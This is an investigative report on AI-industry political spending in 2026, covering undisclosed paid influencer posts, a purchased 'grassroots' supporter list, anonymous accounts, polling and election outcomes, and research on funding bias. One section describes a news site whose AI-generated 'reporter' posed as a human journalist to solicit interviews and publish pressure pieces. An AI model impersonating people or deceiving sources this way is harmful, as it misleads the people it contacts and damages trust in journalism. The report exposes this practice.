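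This evidence leaves little doubt that Urban Legend tracked the links, and it probably paid for most of the posts. It is much less certain who hired Urban Legend. Apart from the one post that named Build American AI, the evidence is indirect. Several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, and others defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China. But a company that benefits from an article hasn't necessarily paid to spread it. The content doesn't point to a single sponsor either. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and it would be odd for a group funded by OpenAI's president to pay for that. Three articles urged caution about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

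Some of the articles may also have been paid for. The website Trending Politics filed four of its five pieces in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, ran an unsigned article praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend's first link to it came less than two and a half hours after publication. If both inferences are right, a reader could follow an undisclosed paid recommendation to an article that was itself an advertisement.

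### Why the law didn't require a name

Two federal agencies deal with hidden sponsorship in the United States, and a paid post about a political issue can fall between them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices in commerce, and its Endorsement Guides explain how the ban applies to endorsements. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much it trusts the recommendation. Such connections include payment, free products and family ties. An influencer who is paid $5,000 to praise a face cream has to say so where viewers will notice. If she doesn't, the FTC can act against her, and sometimes against the advertising agency and the manufacturer.

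The guides apply equally to praise for a product, a company or a whole industry, so they arguably cover a paid video about how much American AI helps a busy parent. A paid video about the Chinese threat is less clearly covered because it offers nothing for sale. The FTC regulates commerce, and the First Amendment protects political argument much more strongly than it protects advertising. The FTC also has little power over nonprofits. It can regulate one that works for its members' profit, as some trade associations do, but Build American AI could argue that it isn't that kind of organisation.

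Even where the guides apply, the word "ad" may be enough disclosure. That works for face cream, because viewers can see from the jar on screen who is selling it. But nothing on screen in a video about national security identifies the buyer, so a creator can follow the ordinary practice of her trade without telling viewers who paid.

Federal Election Commission (FEC) rules require super PACs and other political committees to state on their public advertising who paid for it. Anyone else must do so when an advertisement calls for the election or defeat of a federal candidate, asks for political donations, or names a candidate on television or radio shortly before an election. Build American AI is a nonprofit, not a political committee, and a TikTok video that warns about China and mentions no candidate meets none of these conditions, so the rules don't require it to disclose who paid.

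The rule might not have covered the posts even if they had named a candidate. The FEC's internet rules cover messages that someone pays to place on another person's website or app. An influencer usually posts on her own account for free, and the sponsor pays her instead of the platform. When the commission extended its rules to more kinds of online advertising in 2022, it left out a proposal to cover content that a sponsor pays people to promote. California goes further in its own elections, requiring people to disclose when a campaign committee pays them to post about a candidate or ballot measure. That law wouldn't cover a video about competition with China either.

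The public may eventually learn a little more from tax returns. A nonprofit must list its five highest-paid outside contractors that earned more than $100,000, so an agency might be listed. But the return for 2026 may not come out until late 2027, and it needn't name the creators the agency paid. The Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint won't provide this information, because it concerns the super PACs' payments for candidate advertising.

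### The 500,000 supporters

Build American AI advertised under its own name to recruit supporters, but didn't mention the advertising when it called more than 500,000 of them "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* uncovered the advertising in data from Google and Meta.

By the start of March 2026 the advertisements had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and drawn 10 million to 12 million views. If they produced all of the 500,000 names, each name cost $1.00 to $1.20 and took 20 to 24 views. Transformer inferred that the group had built its list mainly through the advertisements. The figures make that plausible, but they don't show how many people signed up some other way. Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, about enough to pay the lower estimate of the advertising cost. Its leaders later told the Washington publication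 Punchbowl that the list had close to a million names.

Some of those people may not have known what they were joining. In its advertisements, the group asked them to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", which a supporter of strict regulation could also endorse, and another asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard. In other advertisements, the group said more openly that it opposed "state-by-state AI rules". Its website offers a letter for supporters to send to legislators that reads "let's clear away unnecessary regulations".

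Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign. They could reasonably have argued that charities and campaigns of every kind advertise for supporters, and that someone who signs up after seeing an advertisement may be as sincere as someone who heard about the cause from a neighbour. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. That is too harsh, because Transformer found that many of the names seem to belong to real people. But the word "grassroots" is misleading, because it suggests that the movement's members started it. The group could show that its supporters are committed by publishing how many of them have written to a legislator or come to a meeting.

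A list like this can be useful to an industry even if most people on it do nothing more. Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the exchange Coinbase, graded candidates on their cryptocurrency policies, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. In Transformer's view, few of its advocates became effective organisers. But the industry could now talk about the "crypto voter" instead of a handful of rich donors, and politicians who dismissed its arguments risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents. Journalists who doubted that there were many such voters had to add that Stand With Crypto's figures contradicted them.

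### A reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a Michael Chen asking him to comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen gave the full title of an article he had supposedly not yet written, and would only do the interview in writing. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published by Model Republic on 24 April, Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly software.

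Acutus had opened on 29 December 2025 and had already published 94 articles, on subjects from AI policy to pharmacy reform, without naming any writers or editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It classified 69 per cent as entirely AI-generated, another 28 per cent as partly so, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Pangram's makers claim that it almost never classifies human writing as AI-generated, and Johnston finds the claim credible. But Pangram analyses only the wording, so its results don't show whether a person gathered the facts before an AI wrote them up, or who ordered the article.

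The site's code was better evidence. The operators of Acutus had left parts of their private editing system in the code that a visitor's browser downloads to display the page. Johnston found a form with a box for "AI Background Context", a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a place to suggest questions for an "AI interviewer". Another public address returned the internal record of every article, which showed that an automated reviewer checked each draft for faults such as inaccurate quotations and proposed corrections. Whoever dealt with the corrections typically took 44 seconds from the first to the last, and published the article 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway.

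Anyone with a browser could have repeated these checks, so readers don't have to take Johnston's word for them. They show that software almost certainly wrote most of the site and very likely sent the interview requests too. At least one expert took those requests for real journalism. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, told his LinkedIn followers that he had been glad to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists.

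Acutus could do harm even though hardly anyone read it. John Sherman, a former broadcaster who campaigns about the dangers of AI, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's video company and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Those questions alone could have cost him business.

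Johnston then tried to work out who ran the site and found only four posts on X that linked to it, two of which Patrick Hynes had written or reposted. Hynes runs Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, and lives in New Hampshire, a state that Acutus covered surprisingly often. One article quoted him as an expert, and others took positions that suited Novus's publicly listed clients, including PhRMA, the trade group for drug manufacturers. Acutus published an article attacking the companies that manage prescription benefits ten days before President Trump signed a reform of them that PhRMA had wanted. The site's internal log listed "PhRMA statements" as a source, although the article quoted nobody from PhRMA. Each of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they make Novus the most likely operator, though Johnston had no contract or record of payment to prove it.

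Johnston's case that Leading the Future was involved was much weaker. Novus also lists as a client Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Roughly 14 of the articles on Acutus, about 15 per cent, were about AI, and Johnston thought they repeated the super PAC's arguments. But Targeted Victory has other clients and might have hired Novus for something unrelated, and many people outside the super PAC make the same arguments about AI. Johnston acknowledged the uncertainty by writing "If I'm right". He was less careful when he wrote that OpenAI itself appeared to be funding the site, since the donations on record came from Greg Brockman and his wife.

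Leading the Future's reply supplied part of the missing evidence. "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article," it posted, adding that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used Acutus and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. It didn't name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used Acutus for, so it's unclear whether any of the super PAC's money paid for the articles about AI. Obsolete later wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics. That claim goes further than what Johnston had shown, and Leading the Future didn't mention Build American AI in its statement.

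The denial may be true. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) says that political money passes through so many consultants and agencies that funders can honestly claim ignorance. A funder who did know could make the same claim, and the intermediaries would make it hard to disprove, so the denial is weak evidence either way. The vendor's contract and invoices would be much better evidence, and Leading the Future could publish them.

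Acutus was still online in August but had published nothing new since Johnston exposed it. Plagiarism Today called it a dismal failure, with almost no traffic and no reason for anyone to visit. But its operators may not have been relying on visitors. They offered the articles free to other publishers and set up the site so that AI companies' programs could easily read it, perhaps hoping that chatbots would repeat its claims.

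### Two anonymous accounts

According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Johnston later worked together to connect two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI. The accounts seemed to be on opposite sides of the argument. "Doomers are dumb" ridiculed people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as a frightening member of that group. One of his posts answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". In others he called supporters of AI "assimilated" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling systems.

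The rifle post appeared two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry insiders who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". If someone in Leading the Future's network wrote John Doomer's posts, that person was fabricating the kind of rhetoric the industry blamed its critics for. Obsolete doesn't suggest that the attacker had seen the account.

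The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reported that almost everyone sharing the accounts' posts was affiliated with the super PAC. It named Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the super PAC, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. The posts they shared included memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. People who share a post probably like it, but sharing it doesn't show that they wrote it or paid for it.

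The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its headline goes well beyond its report, which describes the accounts as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. It would need evidence of a payment to justify the word "funding". "False flag" implies that the author wanted readers to think the threats came from a real opponent of AI. John Doomer could have been a crude parody, as the dryer lint suggests, although someone who saw only the rifle might not have recognized it as one.

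Neither Obsolete nor The Tech Oversight Project reports an answer from Build American AI about the accounts. Johnston also found that sexualised spam accounts were boosting posts from organisations that Leading the Future backs. This is even weaker evidence, because anyone can buy such boosts for anyone else, including an opponent they want to embarrass.

### Who pays the investigators

Much of this evidence comes from people who want tighter rules for AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes The Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed The Midas Project and Encode during its legal fight with Elon Musk, so Johnston and Calvin already had reason to dislike OpenAI. Johnston also says the political operation behind Leading the Future attacked him personally through an anonymous account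 that posted AI-generated messages.

Johnston doesn't say in his article on Acutus who funds The Midas Project. One reader praised the investigation in the comments but thought he should have explained who he was and where his money came from. The request is fair because he investigates hidden sponsors, and he could have answered it in a sentence.

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has received grants from Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic helps fund Public First Action, the main opponent of Leading the Future. Transformer has nevertheless criticised Public First Action for keeping its own operations opaque while accusing its opponents of trying to buy an election. In the article on the supporter list, it also noted that Public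 First Action claims to be fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

These interests matter most where readers have to rely on an investigator's judgement. Readers can check Transformer's figures against the political advertising data that Google and Meta publish, and Dowdell put the data behind his links online. Johnston's link between a New Hampshire publicist and a national super PAC depended on his own reading of client lists and talking points until Leading the Future admitted that one of its vendors had used the site.

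## Has the spending changed opinions or votes?

Industry money could have changed public opinion of AI, election results, legislators' decisions, or the beliefs of people in the industry. It could have affected some of these without affecting the others. For example, Leading the Future could lose every race it entered and still scare a senator into dropping a bill, and a16z's podcasts could persuade founders even if most voters never heard them.

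### Public opinion

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Their answers are the best record of American opinion on AI. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults this question between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

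| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern about AI rose sharply in the first half of 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and has changed little since. Build American AI began its $10 million campaign for preemption between the last two surveys and was paying influencers by the spring. Concern rose two points over that year, a change small enough to be due to chance.

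Concern about AI has risen among young adults, which the average for all adults doesn't show. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Over the same two years, the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Andreessen's argument that new industries will hire the displaced workers doesn't seem to be becoming more widely accepted.

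A second pair of surveys covers a shorter period in more detail. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares a survey of 1,320 American citizens in June and July 2026 with one from February and March. In the summer, 39 per cent expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years, down from 42 per cent in the spring, a difference within the margin of error. Only 18 per cent of the summer respondents expected it to do good. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 per cent in the spring and 68 per cent in the summer, also statistically unchanged.

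However, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. Build American AI announced its data-centre advertising campaign in August, after the interviews had ended, so the increase isn't evidence that the campaign failed. It may explain why the group thought it needed one.

Other pollsters found even more opposition, partly because they asked differently. In March, Gallup (2026) offered no neutral answer. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven in ten respondents opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed. In the same month, 53 per cent told Gallup that they opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Gallup had never asked about data centres before, so its figure can't show whether opposition has changed.

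Wording may also explain some of the contrast with an online poll that RMG Research conducted for Leading the Future in May, in which 52 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact. Only 12 per cent of respondents in that poll didn't take a side, whereas 35 per cent in the Annenberg survey said the good and bad effects would be equal. But nearly all of that 35 per cent would have to lean towards optimism to raise Annenberg's 18 per cent to 52. The two polls also sampled different populations, since RMG questioned only registered voters.

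Leading the Future hopes that people who use AI will fear it less. In the Annenberg results, 54 per cent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of the heaviest users. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, party, education and other differences. This fits the group's theory, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. Heavy users were about as hostile to local data centres as everyone else, so even a successful campaign to get people using AI might not help companies build them.

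On competition with China, people who expected AI to hurt the United States outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 percentage points. The industry has spent heavily on this subject, and the result could mean either that its message failed or that it persuaded viewers that China is about to win the race. The industry's most popular argument was about medicine. Medical research was the only one of 13 subjects on which optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 per cent to 16 per cent.

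A series of polls can't show what Americans would have thought without the advertisements. Concern might have reached 55 per cent without them, since people also heard news that year of rogue AI agents and higher electricity bills, and safety groups were advertising too. It might just as easily have been 52 per cent. Researchers would need to compare people who saw the advertisements with similar people who didn't.

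### What experiments on advertising have found

Political scientists have run many experiments comparing people who see a political advertisement with people who don't, though mostly on candidates. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements, most of them made for the 2016 presidential race, on about 34,000 people. In 59 experiments, randomly chosen participants watched campaign advertisements while others watched an unrelated one, and then everyone answered questions about the candidates. On average, the campaign advertisements changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They changed intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and the results varied little with the viewer's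 party or the time of year.

If the 0.7-point effect were real and lasted until election day, an advertisement seen by everyone in a district with 250,000 voters would gain its candidate about 1,750 votes. That could decide a very close race, but not one in which the candidate was ten points behind.

Most people already had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so advertisements may do more for candidates voters don't know. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaigning has an average effect of zero on vote choice in general elections. It found effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters can't simply follow their party. Leading the Future therefore had good reason to spend most of its money on primaries.

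Tests of messages about AI are scarcer and weaker. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reported that at $50 a month, only a third of the original supporters remained. These changes are far larger than any Coppock and his colleagues measured. But the pollsters asked people to imagine a definite cost, whereas an advertiser has to convince them that a promised benefit is real. Asking the same person twice can also make opinion look easier to change than it is, because people can infer from the second question that their answer is expected to change.

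A better test would randomly assign people to watch one of Build American AI's videos, a video from a safety group or neither, and then question them again weeks later. No such test of either side's advertising seems to be public. Build American AI could also have run a larger test in its data-centre campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, by drawing lots to decide which television markets saw the advertisements first. Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists do this with its advertising in 2006. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) found that the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effects soon faded.

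### The November 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that count two days after the vote. The total covers both camps, and Leading the Future's network spent less than half of it.

The network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina, more than the industry spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

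Few of the other races were close. Sledge compared spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5 per cent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, because Sledge published that figure five days before the vote and the money for Graham alone came to 6 per cent of the $79 million. The networks also cut their spending from $50.7 million in the primaries to $8.5 million in the weeks before the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

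Wins in safe seats are weak evidence that a group's spending changed results. If a group supports 20 candidates who would each have a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help, it should expect about 19 victories even if it spends nothing. If it spends $5 million and 19 of them win, the money may not have changed any result. White noted that Fairshake, which padded its 2026 record with such races, had cited a 91 per cent success rate in 2024 as proof that "the voters last year were clear".

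Leading the Future can more plausibly claim success in the primaries. It told Axios that it wanted allies in the next Congress who would pass a national framework for AI, and by May several candidates it backed had won their primaries. It spent $1.1 million on two Georgia Republicans, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, who both won nominations for seats that were safe for their party. Its three Republican candidates in Texas and North Carolina had won in March. It did less well with Democrats. In Illinois it backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

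A primary for a safe seat can be competitive, and its winner will almost certainly go to Congress, so these victories may have been worth far more to the industry than any in November. But a group that supports promising candidates will often win whether or not its advertisements work. To tell whether the money helped, one would need to know how Gaines and Kingston were doing before it arrived and how similar candidates did without it. The cryptocurrency industry also did better in primaries than in the general election. White found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive primaries and runoffs went to races that turned out as it wanted, but Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races in the general election.

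The losses in November are just as hard to interpret because Republicans did badly generally. Leading the Future's network had spent nearly twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats, so a swing to the Democrats would have hurt its record even if every advertisement had gained votes. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either the network or the safety groups lost. This suggests that their party mattered more than who paid for their advertisements.

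*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) described Texas Democrats at every level campaigning against data centres. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa demanded a moratorium on new centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, whose data centre policy Build American AI had praised. The Democrats' position may have won them votes, especially in rural counties, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other issues on which they were also gaining ground that night.

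The local ballot measures are better evidence about data centres because voters weren't choosing between parties. Voters passed 40 of 41 measures to restrict the centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures were spread across ten states. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg headline saying that only one town had voted in favour of the centres. Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

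These places were not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. A vote against a nearby data centre also doesn't imply support for safety tests on AI models. Without knowing what the industry spent in each town, nobody can tell whether its advertising failed there or never ran. Still, opposition was so widespread that Build American AI's data-centre campaign clearly hadn't solved the industry's problem by November.

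The money may even have hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed in June that the industry's groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. By October, according to *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026), some of the industry's richest donors were holding back because their support might do a candidate more harm than good. Graham's defeat is consistent with that fear, but one race in a bad year for her party can't confirm it.

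### Did the threat change what legislators do?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said both sides' spending was partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future's attack on Bores was a warning, and the safety groups' support for him was a promise to back anyone else who led a push for regulation.

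Fairshake helped to defeat other candidates besides Sherrod Brown in 2024. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, and both lost (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Piper reasonably infers from the incentives that this "probably" made many other candidates reluctant to propose rules for cryptocurrency.

Piper argues that the method won't work for AI. Most voters pay little attention to cryptocurrency, so a politician can give the industry what it wants and few constituents will notice. If voters care about AI, a politician who gives in risks losing votes. Her argument depends on how much they care, and in June the evidence was mixed. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue it measured, but still ranked 29th out of 39. A legislator could conclude that most voters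 want stricter rules but few would change their vote over them.

Politicians have shown little sign in public of fearing the AI industry. Micah Lasher, who beat Alex Bores in New York, told the AI companies on the night he won that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Intercept found general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. A coalition led by The Tech Oversight Project urged House Democrats, including Josh Gottheimer and Yvette Clarke, to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, according to the project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*. The coalition hoped to make the industry's support as politically damaging as its opposition.

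Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin present this as a sign that the group had lost sight of its goals. The group might instead have been seeking goodwill from a candidate who was going to win anyway, but a group trying to frighten supporters of regulation would be unlikely to reward one.

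These examples come from people willing to speak publicly, and the legislators most worried about an attack are the least likely to say so. Congress had still passed no major law on AI by October. Intimidation could explain that, but Congress often fails to pass laws and was already divided over AI before Leading the Future existed. Better evidence might come from comparing how many AI bills vulnerable members sponsored before and after August 2025 with the same numbers for members whom no super PAC could realistically defeat. If only the vulnerable members sponsored fewer, fear of the money would be a plausible reason. Aides' accounts of bills that were weakened or abandoned would also help.

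The industry may not need to frighten many people. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that the aim of supporting candidates in safe seats may be to gain a few friends in Congress, where a few members who can stop regulation are sometimes as useful as many who can pass it. For example, a friendly committee chair can decline to hold a hearing without a recorded vote. If so, the primary victories matter more than the defeat in South Carolina, but their effect won't be visible until the new members have dealt with an AI bill.

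White predicts the opposite for cryptocurrency. Much of the super PACs' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and she expects that fear to decline now that Brown is back in the Senate. Leading the Future never built a record as frightening as Fairshake's, so it has less of a reputation to lose or to threaten people with.

### What people in the industry concluded

A month before the election, Sam Altman told Politico that the industry's spending on candidates was clearly not working (the interview appeared in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания*, 2026). He didn't believe money in politics would make people like AI more, and thought the industry had to fix the problems that worried them. He also doubted that President Trump's decision to rename AI "superintelligence" would help.

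Altman's emphasis changed between August and October. In August he told a podcast host that the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). Better advertising might solve the problem if poor explanation is the cause. By October he was saying that people had understandable reasons for their dislike.

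Altman knows the industry well, but he had an interest in criticising Leading the Future because doing so helped him distance himself from the super PAC. OpenAI's president had helped to fund it and then withdrawn a second gift, and the company's lobbyists had begun to support some of the safety rules that Anthropic favoured. Altman was also talking mainly about whether the public liked AI, and Leading the Future could fairly reply that its aim was instead to elect allies.

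Some donors reached the same conclusion. A spokesman for Ron Conway said the investor regretted ever giving to Leading the Future, and Hashim and Irwin noted that the group reported no new donations between July and September. The group still had plenty to spend, which may explain the lack of donations but not Conway's regret. Hashim and Irwin blamed its troubles mainly on a bad prediction. The group had backed preemption without an equivalent federal law, and the AI incidents of 2026 then made that position very hard to defend.

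It is less clear whether owned media have changed minds inside the industry, where a16z says its audience is. No repeated survey of founders or AI researchers seems to separate those who follow the firm's channels from those who don't. Opinion among the most prominent insiders moved away from the firm's position during 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported slowing the most advanced work. Seeing their own systems misbehave probably influenced them more than any podcast did.

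Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. Hashim and Irwin expect it to regroup for 2028 with a much more partisan plan, which would mean no longer seeking allies in both parties.

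## What does research show about funding and bias?

Industry funding may have changed what media hosts and writers said about AI, even if they persuaded few people. Almost nobody has measured this. Researchers have measured whether funding affects the results of drug trials, the coverage in newspapers that sell advertising to car makers and, less precisely, journalism supported by foundations.

### How money can tilt content

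Funders can intervene directly in news coverage. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) cites earlier research in which news organisations in developing countries said donors had phoned to suggest stories or complain about published ones.

Self-censorship can happen without any instruction from a funder. Journalists at nonprofit investigative outlets in Africa told another researcher they worried that funders who disliked their approach would not renew their grants. A reporter with that worry may drop a story before anyone objects to it, so investigators will find no email telling her to.

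A funder can also pay for work on one topic and not another. A newspaper with a grant to cover malaria will publish more about malaria, and every article may be accurate while other diseases get less attention than they deserve.

Like funding, dependence on access gives people a reason not to offend a company. Scientists who study social media need the platforms' data, and film-makers who work inside AI laboratories need the laboratories to let them in.

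A funder can also select people who already agree with it, as a16z set out to do with its "strategically aligned" podcasts. An owner, such as OpenAI, which owns TBPN, can use all of these methods.

The Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI, told Semafor that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). A firewall can stop a funder from giving orders, but not from choosing sympathetic people.

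### Drug trials

The best evidence comes from medicine, where trial reports usually name the funder and many trials test the same thing, whether a treatment works. Researchers can therefore compare trials that received industry money with trials that didn't. Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers of this kind in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

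Drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

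Careless methods don't explain why sponsored studies report more favourable findings. These studies were as good as others at assigning patients to treatments fairly, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias seems to enter when researchers interpret the results. Lundh and colleagues attribute the favourable findings to biases that the standard checks miss. For example, a company might test its drug against a weak competitor. A more innocent explanation is that companies avoid paying for trials of drugs they expect to fail, so sponsored trials may begin with better drugs.

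The review covers papers published up to February 2015, and Cochrane has not replaced it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides newer figures. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 funded by industry and others (80 per cent). Both percentages are probably high because doctors tend to cite successful trials. The difference between them is more informative, although companies may prefer to share the cost of trials that are likely to fail.

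The gap can be much larger in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper about research on language software, cites a review of nutrition science in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

### Car advertising and safety recalls

Newspapers need advertisers' money, even though advertisers don't own them. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared car makers' advertising in American newspapers with those papers' coverage of safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls make a good test because newspapers depend on both car makers and readers. Car makers would like less coverage of their cars' faults, while readers who drive those cars would like more.

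Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The bias was weaker where newspapers competed with one another for readers, perhaps because a paper that leaves out a recall can lose readers to a rival that reports it. It was stronger where newspapers competed with websites for advertising, since a paper that is short of advertising may be more reluctant to anger a car maker.

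The study can't show whether advertisers complained or editors were cautious without being asked. Its method would still suit media about AI, because serious incidents at AI companies, like recalls, happen regardless of what editors think of the company. Researchers could list every such incident at the main AI companies, measure how much each outlet covered it, and check whether outlets gave less coverage to incidents at companies that paid them.

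### Foundation money

Nonprofit funders also have aims. Scott and colleagues conducted 74 interviews in 2017 with ten foundations, nine organisations that pass on grants, and journalists at 13 nonprofit outlets that covered international news.

Researchers found that the foundations generally didn't try to dictate content. Some held back for the same selfish reason Chris Lehane gave at TBPN, that journalism is more effective when audiences believe it is independent.

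Even so, the money changed what journalists did. Before a grant, a foundation and an editor looked for "areas of alignment" between their priorities, which could take a year and in one case took almost three. Most foundations then paid for projects on particular themes and wanted evidence of impact, such as a change in policy. The grants encouraged longer articles on subjects the foundations cared about, and journalists spent more time on marketing and paperwork. Some outlets couldn't adapt. The editor of Humanosphere, which closed in 2017, blamed its difficulty in finding grants partly on being a journalist "temperamentally unsuited" to sales.

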